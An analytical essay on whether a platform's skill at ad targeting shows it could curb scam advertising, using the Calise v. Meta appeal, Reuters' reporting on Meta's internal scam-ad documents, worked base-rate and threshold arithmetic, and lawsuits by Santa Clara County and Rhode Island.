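# When commercial capability implies a firm could solve a safety problem, and when it does not

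## The argument from commercial skill, and what makes a task adversarial

The capability argument is that a firm's skill at one task shows it could do another, so its failure at the second is a choice. Critics most often apply it to technology companies. They reason that if a company can predict which advertisement a stranger will click on, it can surely recognise a fraudster's advertisement, and if it can build an AI model that writes software, it can stop people from using that model to do harm. Companies tend to reply that the comparison is unfair, because fraudsters try to defeat the company's predictions and people who click on ads do not. Neither claim is always true, and which is nearer the truth depends largely on the task and on what the firm has already tried.

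A federal appeals court heard both claims in 2026. *Calise v. Meta Platforms* began in 2021, when Christopher Calise and other Facebook users sued Meta over money lost to fake ads. Calise himself lost about $49 on a car-engine assembly kit, according to the trade news site MediaPost's *Meta Urges Appeals Court To Throw Out Suit Over Scam Ads*. The users say Meta broke a contract. Meta's terms of service promise "appropriate action" when it learns of harmful content, and its community standards say it removes content that defrauds people. In the first appeal, *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), the Ninth Circuit judges summed up the accusation as one of "actively soliciting, encouraging, and assisting scammers" for money. A district judge let the contract claims go forward in September 2025, and Meta appealed that ruling.

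The users filed their answer in late July 2026. They accused Meta of knowingly letting scammers stay for profit, according to Dinzeo's *Facebook users urge US appeals court to revive scam-ad contract claims* (2026), and told the court that Meta "has the capacity to combat deceptive Facebook ads and keep scammers off" (MediaPost, *Facebook Users To Court*, 2026). Meta replied in the same appeal in September that its terms do not commit it to an "impossible task of preventing a user from ever being exposed to misleading content" (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026).

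These two statements are compatible, because a firm may be able to keep most scammers off its platform and still be unable to keep every user from ever seeing a misleading ad. The judges do not have to choose between the statements, since the appeal depends on whether Meta's terms contain a promise at all.

### The steps of the argument

Written out in full, the capability argument goes like this:

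1. The firm does task A well.
2. Task B uses the same data, engineers and computers.
3. So the firm could do task B.
4. The firm does not do task B.
5. So the firm chooses not to.

The list contains two inferences, one from skill to ability (steps 1 and 2 to step 3) and one from ability to unwillingness (steps 3 and 4 to step 5). They fail for different reasons, and a critic with good evidence for one may have none for the other.

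In the inference from skill to ability, step 2 is mostly true of the largest platforms where data are concerned. *Fraudulent Advertising and Account Integrity* (Gurley and Allen, 2026), a study commissioned by the British communications regulator Ofcom, draws on interviews with seven people who had worked on ad safety at large platforms. It describes the ad systems of Google, Facebook and Amazon as "walled gardens", in which one company runs everything from the advertiser's sign-up to the delivery of the ad and can use all the resulting data for enforcement. A smaller site that sells its ad space through outside vendors has access to only a fraction of this data, so the argument has less force against it. But two tasks can share inputs and still be different. A chess player uses the same brain and board for printed problems and for matches, and may be much better at the problems.

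The inference from ability to unwillingness can fail in other ways. A firm that could do something may not have noticed the need, or may be halfway through building it. Its departments may be working against each other. The firm may also be able to act only by burdening honest customers, in which case not acting is a choice, though perhaps a defensible one.

Critics who make their case in court seldom rely on commercial skill alone. Tech Justice Law's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed for six consumer groups in support of the Calise plaintiffs, opens with Meta's skill at matching ads to the users likeliest to respond and its $59.36 billion of advertising revenue in the second quarter of 2026. But to explain why scams are easier to advertise on Meta than on Google ("not because Meta lacks the technical capacity to do better"), the groups point to how Google deals with bad accounts, not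 to Meta's skill at targeting. The County of Santa Clara's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026) argues similarly. In one heading, the county accuses Meta of choosing "Profits Over Proven Scam-Prevention Measures", and it infers ability from measures that it says had already worked against scams, at Meta or at Google. Both documents come from advocates and lean on press reports of Meta's internal documents, and their allegations are unproven. Their reasoning is still sounder than the five steps above, because past success at task B is much better evidence of ability at task B than success at task A is.

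### Three meanings of "could solve"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "could". Someone who says a firm could solve a problem may mean that it could eliminate the harm, greatly reduce it at a bearable cost, or only do better than it does now.

Meta denies that it could eliminate the harm when it calls this an "impossible task". It is surely right, but few people claim that it could, since nobody expects a bank or a police force to eliminate fraud. The weaker claim, that a firm could do better, is true of nearly every organisation at nearly every time (one more reviewer would catch one more scam), so it gives little reason to blame the firm.

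The real dispute is whether a firm could greatly reduce the harm while keeping the burden bearable. Settling it requires estimates of how far the harm would fall, how large the burden would be, and who would bear it. The burden may fall on the firm, through lower profits, or on honest advertisers, who have to wait for approval. British law already applies this standard. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires the largest services to take proportionate steps to prevent people from encountering fraudulent ads, but it doesn't require them to succeed every time. The practitioners Gurley and Allen interviewed set a similar standard of deterrence, meaning enough protection to make fraud "not worth the effort".

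Both sides in these disputes tend to claim more than they have shown. Critics show that the firm could do better and then argue as if it could reduce the problem greatly and cheaply, while the firm treats evidence that it can't eliminate the problem as evidence that it can't greatly reduce it either.

### The Moon and the ghetto

After 1969, Americans made a grander version of the argument, saying that a country that could put a man on the Moon could surely repair its inner cities. The economist Richard Nelson challenged the comparison in *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977). He agreed that politics was part of the problem, but did not think political will was all that was missing. The Moon landing had a definite goal and rested on strong engineering knowledge, and one agency could pursue it without asking many people to live differently. In the ghetto, people disagreed about what success would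 be and had conflicting interests. Often nobody knew what would work, and knowing how to build rockets did not include knowing how to teach poor children to read.

Nelson (2011) returned to the puzzle three decades later in *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* and found progress as uneven as before. Doctors had learned to prevent or cure many diseases that used to kill or cripple people, while methods of educating children had improved little. Rich countries care about and spend heavily on both, so the difference is hard to attribute to a lack of will.

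A few years before Nelson's book, *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) drew a related distinction between the "tame" problems of science and the "wicked" problems of social policy. Wicked problems have no definitive description, and in a society of many groups there is no objective definition of a fair outcome to check an answer against.

Less of this applies to a technology firm than it may seem. The Moon programme and the schools had little in common except that the government paid for both, whereas ad targeting and fraud detection can share a database and a building. The inference from skill at one task to ability at the other is therefore stronger for the firm than in the case Nelson attacked. Fraud is also not very wicked in Rittel and Webber's sense, since nearly everyone agrees that it is bad, although the line between shoddy and fraudulent goods is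 blurred. Fraud is hard to stop because an opponent is trying to win, a difficulty that neither work put at the centre.

### How ad targeting works

Ad targeting is about as clear an example of a cooperative task as there is. In a cooperative task, the people whom a system predicts or serves gain, or lose nothing, when the system is right. As Gurley and Allen describe it, the platform records what people watch, like, skip, follow and buy, along with their device and location. Its models use these records to estimate each person's interests and how that person will respond to a given ad. The advertiser uploads an ad, describes the audience it wants and picks a goal, such as views, clicks or purchases. Whenever a space opens in someone's feed, the eligible ads compete for it in an automatic auction. The ranking can combine the advertiser's bid, the ad's quality and the likelihood that this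 user will act on it.

Better click predictions raise the platform's income without anyone paying more per click, and users see slightly more relevant ads. Suppose a shoe shop bids $1.00 per click to show a user its ad, and the platform expects 1% of similar users to click. Showing the ad is worth one cent to the platform on average. A bookshop bids 60 cents, but its predicted click rate is 2%, so its ad is worth 1.2 cents and wins (leaving quality aside).

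Within seconds of seeing an ad, the user clicks or scrolls past, which gives the platform another example labeled with the correct result. Purchases take longer to show up, but advertisers report those themselves. Many install tracking code such as the Meta Pixel on their own websites, and Tech Justice Law says Meta tracks millions of sites this way. Advertisers also upload customer lists so the platform can look for similar people. They share this data voluntarily because better data brings them more sales. Advertising supplied about $196 billion of Meta's $201 billion of revenue in 2025, according to the County of Santa Clara's reading of the company's accounts.

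This cooperation has limits. Some users block tracking, and some criminals generate fake clicks to drain an advertiser's budget. But hardly anyone clicks on ads that don't interest them to distort the model's estimate of their tastes. Scammers also cooperate with targeting. Like the shoe shop, they want the auction to place their ads in front of people who are likely to respond, so they have every reason to let the platform learn who did. They become opponents only when the platform tries to determine whether their ads are fraudulent. Skill at targeting therefore helps scammers, which is part of what angers the critics, but it is not evidence that the platform can identify them.

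### Five differences

Fraud detection is an adversarial task because some of the people the system judges gain when it is wrong, and they change their behaviour to cause errors. It differs from ad targeting in the opponent it faces, the feedback it gets on whether it was right, the effect of the base rate, the consequences of an error, and the stability of its target.

The opponent matters most. A fraudster whose ad is refused can change the picture, the wording, the linked website or the account and try again, and each refusal gives a clue about what the defence looks for. Gurley and Allen's interviewees add that these adaptive opponents try several platforms to find the easiest. *Metis AI* (Li, 2026), an essay on computer tasks that resist automation, calls this pattern "adversarial co-evolution" and treats it as a property of the task, whatever model is doing the work. But the essay first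 lists spam classification among the things AI does easily, and later gives spam filtering as a field in which adversaries make any classifier less effective over time (researchers have modelled this contest formally since 2004). Both descriptions are partly right, because sorting an archive of old emails is pattern recognition, while filtering new mail is a contest with senders who have studied the filter. "Adversarial" therefore describes the conditions in which a system works more than its subject matter, and a high score on an archive is weak evidence of performance in use.

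In fraud detection, a platform finds out late, and sometimes never, whether its decisions were right. A victim may wait weeks for a parcel before suspecting anything, and some victims are too embarrassed to report the fraud. The loss shows up at a bank, which may not tell the platform. Bans are even harder to check, because once the platform has removed an advertiser, nobody finds out whether that advertiser would have cheated anyone. Wrongful bans therefore come to light mainly through appeals.

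The base rate of fraud, meaning the share of all cases that are truly fraudulent, is low. Clicks are also rare, so rarity alone does not explain the difference between the two tasks. An auction only has to rank ads correctly by how likely they are to be clicked. A fraud team has to judge particular advertisers, and when fraud is rare, even a small error rate among the honest majority means that many firms are wrongly accused.

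Those mistakes do far more harm than a badly chosen ad, which users scroll past. An honest shop may lose most of its customers if its account is closed, and a fraudster whose account stays open may take someone's savings.

As for stability, people's tastes change, but not in order to escape prediction, so a model of who buys running shoes will still be roughly right next month. Scammers do change their methods to escape detection, so a model trained on last month's scams has partly learned methods they have just stopped using. The better the model works, the sooner they stop. Some things are harder for a fraudster to change. Gurley and Allen list payment details and account characteristics among the signals that platforms use, and a new bank account is harder to get than a new headline.

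### The arithmetic of rare fraud

Suppose a platform shows an ad 1,000,000 times and improves its targeting so that the click rate goes from 1% to 2%. Clicks rise from 10,000 to 20,000, and if the advertiser pays by the click, revenue from the ad doubles. This is a major commercial success even though 980,000 of the displays still led to no click, so a firm can do commercial prediction well while failing 98% of the time.

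Now suppose the same platform has 1,000,000 advertisers, of whom 10,000 (1%) are fraudulent and 990,000 are honest. Its detector is good, with a recall of 95% (it flags 95% of the fraudsters) and a false positive rate of 1% (it wrongly flags 1% of the honest firms).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Honest | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |
| All advertisers | 19,400 | 980,600 | 1,000,000 |

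The detector classifies about 99% of advertisers correctly. Yet its precision, the share of flagged advertisers that are fraudulent, is 9,500 out of 19,400, or 49%. If the platform bans everyone flagged, more than half of its bans hit honest firms. To reach 90% precision at the same recall, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.11%, roughly a ninth of its current rate. If fraudsters adapt until the detector catches only 60% of them, it flags 6,000 fraudsters but still flags 9,900 honest firms, so precision falls to 38%.

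Firms have some right to cite this arithmetic, but it excuses less than it first appears to. The base rate differs from group to group. Among a riskier set of advertisers, 10% of them fraudulent, a detector with the same error rates has a precision of 91%. A platform also doesn't have to ban every advertiser it flags. Suppose it sends all 19,400 flagged advertisers to a further check, which stops 80% of the fraudsters and wrongly turns away 5% of the honest firms. It then bans 7,600 fraudsters and 495 honest firms, a precision of 94%. The other 9,405 honest firms have to go through the check but are not banned. These figures are invented, and a real check would make some of the same errors as the detector. Still, a firm may be able to reduce fraud substantially even if its detector is too inaccurate to act on alone.

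### Where to draw the line

Whether a precision of 49% is good enough depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Let B be the cost of a wrongful ban and H the cost of a missed fraudster, and let p be the estimated probability that a particular advertiser is a fraudster. A ban does harm only if the advertiser is honest, so its expected cost is (1 − p)B. Leaving the advertiser alone does harm only if the advertiser is a fraudster, so the expected cost of that is pH. Banning is the cheaper course when

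(1 − p)B < pH

which rearranges to p > B/(B + H). The enforcement threshold, the probability above which a firm should ban, is therefore

p* = B / (B + H)

If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 50%. If a wrongful ban costs an honest business $1,000 and a missed fraudster costs the public $9,000, the threshold is 10%. At those costs, if a ban is the platform's only tool, it ought to ban the whole flagged group from the example above, including the honest majority.

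The formula does not specify whose costs to count, and much of the argument about unwillingness depends on that choice. Suppose the platform counts only its own. A wrongful ban costs it $950 in future profit. A missed fraudster pays for ads but also causes complaints and some loss of goodwill, for a net cost of $50. With the same detector and the same advertisers, the platform's threshold is now 95%, because it treats a wrongful ban as nineteen times as bad as a missed fraudster. If the fraudster's payments exceed the cost of the complaints and lost goodwill, H is negative for the firm, and no degree of certainty would make a ban profitable. A weak detector is a sign of inability, but a threshold far above the one that the public's costs would justify looks much more like unwillingness, and an outsider with access to the firm's rules could check for it.

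Platforms do bear part of the public's cost. Gurley and Allen's interviewees said that companies have evidence that defrauded users engage less afterwards, so H is larger over several years than over one quarter. They also described a continuing tension between these two horizons. The interviewees were seven former employees speaking from memory, and they gave no figure for H. A high threshold has a further drawback when scammers adapt, because a scammer who learns that the threshold is 95% only has to keep the estimated probability of fraud just below it.

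A platform needs less certainty to justify a milder measure. Suppose that an identity check costs an honest advertiser $20 of time, turns none of them away and stops 80% of fraudsters, which saves $7,200 of the $9,000 on average. By the same reasoning, the check is worthwhile when the probability of fraud exceeds 20/(20 + 7,200), or about 0.3%. Since 1% of all advertisers are fraudulent in this example, the platform should check all of them without using a detector to choose among them.

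### When "adversarial" is an excuse

A firm can also make the opposite error and call a task adversarial to excuse not trying. The word "impossible" makes this error easier. MediaPost's *Tech Group Backs Meta In Fight Over Scam Ads* reported that NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta, Amazon and Google, backed Meta's appeal by warning of an "impossible choice" between writing policies too vague to guide anyone and facing endless lawsuits over promises. That complaint about legal risk is reasonable to raise, but it has no bearing on how many scams a platform could catch.

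Effort against an opponent can still reduce harm. Li may well be right that adversarial co-evolution is an arms race that never converges, but burglars have been learning to defeat locks for centuries, and a street with good locks still loses less than a street without them. Displacement, the movement of harm to another place or victim when one route closes, is a more serious worry. When one platform gets stricter, fraudsters who can choose between platforms will move some of their activity elsewhere, so total harm falls by less than the strict platform's own figures suggest. But every platform could give that as a reason to do nothing, and if they all did, fraudsters could carry on where they are.

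Many parts of an adversarial task involve no opponent, such as reading user reports and closing the accounts of advertisers the firm has already confirmed to be fraudsters. Tech Justice Law's brief emphasizes user reports that, by Meta's own internal count, the company mostly ignored or wrongly rejected. A scammer's ingenuity may explain why a detector missed an ad, but it does not explain why nobody acted on a valid report about it.

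## Scam advertising on Meta's platforms

The count of ignored user reports in Tech Justice Law's brief comes from internal Meta documents, which Reuters described in a series in November and December 2025. The series won a Pulitzer Prize, and the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints it. People in Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety departments wrote the documents over about four years, mostly for one another, so they are better evidence of what the company knew and decided than its statements in court. The documents are also a selection, and Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that they give "a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". His replies mostly explain particular figures and do not deny that the documents are real.

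### How large Meta thought the problem was

In late 2024 Meta projected that 10.1% of its revenue for the year, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, including illegal casinos and banned medical products. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the figure "rough and overly-inclusive". He said Meta had later found the true share to be lower, because many of the ads it had counted were legitimate, but declined to give the corrected number.

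A narrower estimate is harder to dismiss. In December 2024 Meta staff wrote that users saw about 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. This almost certainly counts each display, so one ad shown to a million people counts a million times. The County of Santa Clara, citing the company's reports, says 3.56 billion people use Meta's platforms daily, which works out to about four of these ads per person per day. Another document from late 2024 put the income from these ads at about $7 billion a year, or roughly 4% of Meta's revenue. Stone did not dispute either number in his replies to Reuters.

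Being able to count scam ads doesn't mean Meta could have removed them. A company can have reviewers examine 10,000 random ads by hand, find 400 scams, and estimate that 4% of all its ads are scams without knowing which of the unreviewed ads are fraudulent. Reuters provided better evidence of ability when it found that much of the fraud came from advertisers whom Meta's own warning systems had already flagged. In those cases Meta had particular suspects and had to decide what to do about them.

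Meta's main evidence of progress is that user reports of scam ads fell by 58% worldwide in the 18 months to November 2025. It also said it had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content that year. The number of removals is a poor measure of how many scams remain, since it rises both when scammers submit more ads and when Meta catches a larger share. The fall in reports is more informative, but people also stop reporting when reports achieve nothing. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these, which it aimed to reduce to 75%. Those reports concerned messages, not ads, so they don't refute the 58% figure, but a fall in complaints to a company with that record is weak evidence that fraud has fallen. Regular manual checks of randomly selected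 ads, published with the method, would be much better evidence.

### Bans at 95% certainty

Meta's automated systems estimate the probability that each advertiser is committing fraud. According to Reuters, Meta bans an advertiser only if that estimate is at least 95%. The earlier worked example used this threshold, but its dollar amounts were invented.

Meta therefore treats a wrongful ban (B) as 19 times as costly as a missed fraudster (H), by the formula p* = B/(B + H). If a wrongful ban costs an honest firm $1,000, the threshold is right only if a missed fraudster does about $53 of harm. Christopher Calise alone lost $49 to one fake ad. Four fraudulent campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had been bringing it $67 million a month, and they presumably took more than that from their victims. A 95% threshold is much too high on any plausible estimate of the public's costs.

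That calculation assumes that Meta's scores are calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the advertisers scored at 95% are fraudsters. If only 70% of them are, the system is overconfident, Meta is in effect banning at 70%, and the implied cost ratio falls from 19 to about 2.3. If 99% of them are, the system is underconfident and the ratio rises to 99. A system calibrated on last year's scammers may also misjudge this year's. Reuters did not report any test of calibration, so 19 is the ratio Meta's rule implies if Meta believes its scores.

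The formula also assumes that a firm can only ban an advertiser or leave it alone, and in 2024 Meta introduced a third option. Likely scammers who fall below the ban threshold have to pay more to win an ad auction. Staff called these surcharges "penalty bids" and described them as a centrepiece of the company's work against scams. Suppose the surcharge prevents a share r of the harm a fraudster would do, and costs an honest advertiser C. Banning is now better than surcharging when

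(1 − p)(B − C) < p(1 − r)H

At a threshold of 95%, this gives B − C = 19(1 − r)H. If the surcharge costs honest advertisers little, B is about 9.5 times H when the surcharge prevents half the harm, and about 3.8 times H when it prevents 80%. An effective surcharge would make the 95% threshold much easier to defend, because the suspects Meta doesn't ban would do less harm.

It is unclear whether the penalty works. Stone said that tests in the following months showed a decline in scam reports and a slight decline in ad revenue, but gave no figures. The penalty is also probably least effective against the most harmful scams. In the earlier example, the shoe shop's ad is worth one cent per display to the platform. A scam ad with a 2% click rate normally beats it by bidding just over 50 cents a click. If Meta halves the value of the scammer's bids, the scammer has to bid more than a dollar. A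 seller of worthless phone cases who makes 60 cents a click drops out, but a fraudster who takes $500 from one in every hundred people who click makes $5 a click and can easily pay. The penalty therefore removes the least profitable frauds first and leaves those that take the most money per click from their victims.

The surcharge also gives Meta a reason to keep suspects on the platform, since it sells fewer scam ads but earns more from each one. The County of Santa Clara regards this as sharing in the fraud and argues: "To prevent fraud, Meta need only reject those scam ads." The county writes as if Meta already knew which ads were scams, when it only knew which ones probably were. If the average suspect below the line has a 75% chance of being a fraudster, rejecting all of them means rejecting one honest advertiser for every three fraudsters. Given what scams cost the public, this is probably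 still worth doing, and Meta could have asked suspects for proof of identity before deciding.

Meta's rules on repeat offenders raise a similar problem. According to a 2024 document, a small advertiser could be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, and some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes. The second number doesn't by itself show that Meta was lenient, because an honest retailer that runs 100,000 ads will collect 1,000 strikes from a detector with a 1% false positive rate. It would be more sensible to judge advertisers by the share of their ads that break the rules. By that measure, Meta's handling of Beijing Tengze Technology looks much worse. The company was among Meta's 200 largest advertisers worldwide, and in 2024 Meta found that more than half of its ads broke the rules on deceptive practices. Meta responded by charging the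 company more, and told Reuters that it later cut ties, without saying when.

### What enforcement was allowed to cost

Honest caution about wrongful bans could explain a weak detector or a high threshold, but it less easily explains a limit on lost revenue. Reuters reported that in the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The manager in charge wrote "Let's be cautious" and explained that the limit covered lost revenue from scam ads as well as from honest ads blocked by mistake. Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, but the manager seems to have understood it as one and referred to "specific revenue guardrails".

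In November 2024, Meta staff estimated that scam ads presenting "higher legal risk" brought in $3.5 billion every six months. If the vetting team had spent its whole allowance of $135 million in lost revenue on those ads and made no mistakes, it could have removed less than 4% of them by value. The limit may have been looser, because when a platform removes a scam ad from an auction, the next bidder pays for the space. If the replacement brings in 90 cents for each dollar the scammer would have paid, $135 million is enough to remove $1.35 billion of scam ads. Reuters did not report whether Meta subtracted replacement revenue when it counted the loss.

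Even on the looser reading, Meta should have capped wrongful bans to protect honest advertisers. Instead, its cap on lost revenue included revenue from scammers, so the more fraud the team found, the sooner it had to stop.

Meta did plan to reduce the problem. After meeting with its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in October 2024, executives set targets to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. The County of Santa Clara points out that Meta could meet such targets simply by growing. The first target would cut the share by more than a quarter, but Meta's revenue rose from $164.5 billion in 2024 to about $201 billion in 2025, so a 7.3% share would still have meant about $14.7 billion from banned ads, only 12% less than the year before.

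Meta also considered fines in deciding how strictly to police scam ads. Staff expected penalties of up to $1 billion and noted that the income from the legally riskier scam ads almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. The same document recorded a decision by Meta's leaders to act only when regulators were about to act. Stone denied that this was company policy. Meta does ban people, which a platform that weighed only fines against advertising income would never do. It must therefore consider something else as well, such as the annoyance of users and legitimate advertisers, which Stone gave as its reasons for fighting scams.

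Some of Meta's inability in 2024 resulted from its earlier choices. When a firm says its detector is too inaccurate to justify more bans, it is fair to ask what it spent on the detector. Staff wrote in 2022 of a "lack of investment" in automated scam detection, when the company classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem. In 2023 Meta laid off everyone on the team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands. It also told safety staff to restrict their use of computing resources, which it wanted for virtual reality and AI. Stone said that substantially more people had since been working on scam ads.

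### Scams that broke no rule

In the autumn of 2024, police in Singapore gave Meta a list of 146 scams aimed at people there. Meta's staff concluded that only 23% of them broke the company's rules. The other 77% broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter", according to a presentation. They included ads for fake concert tickets, offers of 80% off a designer brand, and job ads from people pretending to represent large technology companies.

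Even a perfect system for finding violations of Meta's rules would therefore have caught 34 of the 146 and left 112 running. Staff found the same gap in the rules in April 2025, when they came across an account in the name of Canada's prime minister that had run $250,000 of scam cryptocurrency ads. "Current policies would not flag this account!" one of them wrote. Stone told Reuters that Meta removed those ads for other reasons.

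Meta has a partial excuse, because some real shops do sell designer clothes at 80% off, and an ad for a fake ticket may look exactly like an ad for a real one. The Singapore police probably knew from victims that the tickets never came, which Meta could not have seen in the ad. The police also chose the 146 cases, so those cases may not be typical. But once the police had identified the ads as fraudulent, Meta did not need to detect anything. It only needed a rule that allowed it to remove ads on that basis. Scammers will look for gaps in any set of rules, but a company can close the gaps they find by writing better rules, which is hardly a technical problem.

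### What targeting added

Meta's skill at targeting not only fails to stop scams but also steers them towards people who have already fallen for one or come close. Meta's staff noted that users who click on a scam ad are likely to see more of them, because its ad personalisation system treats the click as a sign of interest. Suppose the system expects an average user to click on a certain cryptocurrency ad 1% of the time, and expects 3% from someone who has clicked on similar ads before. At the same bid, the ad is worth three times as much in the auction to reach the second person.

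The system makes this mistake because it predicts clicks correctly. The County of Santa Clara describes newer versions that learn from a longer history of each person's behaviour, which would presumably make the effect stronger. The ad-writing tools have a similar weakness. When Jeff Horwitz, one of the Reuters reporters, bought test ads that promised returns of 10% a week, Meta's software offered ten AI-generated variants, one of which began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" Horwitz rejected them because some made false claims that Reuters' rules forbade. The original ads reached more than 20,000 people in a week.

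Meta's skill at knowing what its users respond to does not identify scammers, but Meta could have used it to protect some users. According to Reuters, Meta calculates the odds that an advertiser is a fraudster before the ad auction begins. It also knows who has clicked on suspicious ads. It could combine the two and stop showing suspected advertisers' ads to people who have clicked on such ads before. An honest advertiser under suspicion would lose only a small part of its audience, which is much less harmful than a ban, so Meta could act at a much lower threshold than the 95% it uses for bans. Scammers could respond by opening new accounts with no history, and the measure would not protect anyone who had not yet clicked on a suspicious ad.

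### The China team

All of this concerns what Meta might have done. In China the company tried, for about half a year, and then stopped.

China blocks its citizens from using Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise there to people abroad. Meta's sales to these advertisers rose from $7.4 billion in 2022 to $18.4 billion in 2024. Meta calculated that about 19% of this money came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content, and that about a quarter of all such ads on its platforms worldwide came from China. In 2024 it set up a team to deal with them. During the second half of that year, the team cut banned ads from 19% to 9% of Meta's revenue from China.

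A document from late 2024 records that the team was then "asked to pause" its work after an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Meta disbanded the team, lifted a freeze on admitting new Chinese ad agencies, and shelved other measures that had done well in internal tests. By mid-2025 the banned share was back to about 16%.

Meta gives a different account. Stone told Reuters that the team was always meant to be temporary. Zuckerberg did not order it to disband, Stone said, but told staff to "redouble efforts" against scams everywhere, including in China. Stone added that over 18 months automated systems had blocked or removed 46 million ads that came through Meta's Chinese partners, usually before anyone saw them. In February 2025, managers dropped the goal of bringing Chinese ads up to the standard of the rest of the world, which Stone described as a decision to focus on the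 most serious harms globally.

The episode is a better natural experiment than most. The share of banned ads fell after the crackdown began and rose again after it ended, so any other cause would have to have come and gone at the same time. One candidate is the season, because honest retailers advertise more before Christmas, which lowers the banned share even if no scams are removed. But legitimate ad sales would have had to more than double within half a year to bring the share from 19% to 9%, which is hardly credible. The evidence still has weaknesses, because Meta changed several things at once, the numbers are its own, and nobody has described a comparable market that it left alone. The banned share also includes gambling and pornography, so the fall in scams alone may have been larger or smaller.

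The rebound erased about 70% of the gain. Meta may have caused it by withdrawing its effort, or resellers and advertisers may have found ways around the controls, which they might have done even if the team had stayed.

There is good evidence that scam advertisers were trying to evade Meta's controls. Meta sells most of its advertising in China through 11 large agencies. These share their accounts with smaller agencies, which serve advertisers Meta never deals with. Propellerfish, a London consultancy that Meta hired to study the problem, found an industry of specialists who evade Meta's controls, using software to disguise ads and AI-generated documents to pass checks. In May 2025, Meta's staff wrote that "it's likely the revenue will return" if Meta closed the accounts advertisers were using, because they expected the advertisers to move their ads to other accounts soon afterward.

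But Meta itself had created several of the routes open to these advertisers. Its systems often take down a flagged ad at once, as Horwitz confirmed in an early test. Flagged ads bought through the large Chinese agencies, however, stayed up until a human had reviewed them, which could take days or never happen. Staff noted that the delay gave scammers enough time to carry out their scams. Horwitz ran the test ads through accounts with this protection. In May 2025 staff examined 800 Chinese accounts that had produced $28 million of violating ads in a month, and more than three-quarters of the spending came from protected accounts. When one of them asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, a colleague replied that "the revenue impact is too high". Staff instead proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million.

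The newly admitted agencies cannot explain much of the rebound on their own, at least at the level Meta measured in late 2024. Their ads were then worth $240 million a year, and half of them by value broke the rules. That $120 million was about 0.7% of revenue from China, while the rebound was seven percentage points. Stone said Meta froze admissions again late that year. Most of the new banned ads must therefore have come through agencies and accounts that already had access, or through new ones admitted after that measurement.

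The data do not show exactly how much of the rise came from withdrawn effort and how much from advertisers adapting. Withdrawn effort still looks like the larger part. Advertisers had every reason to adapt while the team was at work, yet the share halved, then rose within months of Meta loosening its controls. Had the team stayed, the share would probably have risen somewhat, perhaps from 9% to 11% or 12%, but adaptation alone seems unlikely to have restored most of the old level in about half a year. Meta did mention the "adversarial" nature of the Chinese market in its February 2025 document, but it was explaining why it would settle for the existing level of harm, having recently shown that it could achieve a lower one.

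The cost of continuing was about $1.8 billion a year (ten percentage points of $18.4 billion), or 1.1% of Meta's 2024 revenue, before subtracting whatever other advertisers would have paid for the same space. That is roughly seven times the 0.15% that Meta allowed its vetting team to cost it in the following half-year. A company of Meta's size could bear this cost, but any manager with a sales target would consider it significant.

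### The public lawsuits

Governments began to sue within weeks of the first stories, starting with the US Virgin Islands in December 2025. The *Complaint* (2025) from the Virgin Islands Department of Licensing and Consumer Affairs alleges that Meta "knowingly and intentionally" exposes users to fraud to increase engagement and revenue. Meta told Reuters that it strongly disagreed.

Santa Clara County filed its suit on 11 May 2026 in the county's superior court, under California's laws on false advertising and unfair competition. It wants an injunction, civil penalties and restitution for the money people lost (Fortune, 2026). The county's outside lawyers, Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann (2026), make a nearly pure version of the capability argument. In *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution*, they infer Meta's "capacity to protect the public if it chose" from its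 scale and its $201 billion of revenue, and one of the firm's partners says Meta "had every tool at its disposal". Revenue shows that Meta could pay for more enforcement, but not that the enforcement would work.

The complaint is more careful, since it relies on measures already tried, chiefly the China team's and the identity checks that Google adopted. The county also makes the unusual legal argument that Meta's defences against scam ads are a product with design defects, including the surcharge for suspected scam advertisers and the weighing of lost revenue. One of the tests it proposes for a defect is whether the benefits of the design outweigh its risks. Applying that test would bring a court close to the question that matters most, which is whether Meta could have greatly reduced the harm at a bearable cost. The county's most serious allegation, that Meta can raise the 95% threshold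 to let in more illicit ads when it needs to meet a revenue target, has the least support. The county makes this claim "on information and belief", which means that it suspects this but cannot yet prove it.

Rhode Island sued Meta on 22 October 2026 and was the first state to do so, according to the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*. Horwitz and Paul (2026) covered the filing for Reuters in *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*. The state is seeking penalties and an injunction under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Its case starts from Meta's public claim that it had robust tools for finding and removing fraudulent ads. The state says Meta ignored some of what those tools found and refused to use other tools. Either would make Meta's claim misleading, so the state can in principle win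 without proving how many scams Meta could have stopped.

Rhode Island also cites Meta's commercial skill, claiming that the company "knowingly and intentionally" used people's data to help advertisers reach those most likely to respond to scams. The Reuters stories support the weaker claim that Meta knew its system showed more scam ads to people who had clicked on them, and kept the system running. That is still bad, but it is different from deliberately finding vulnerable people for fraudsters.

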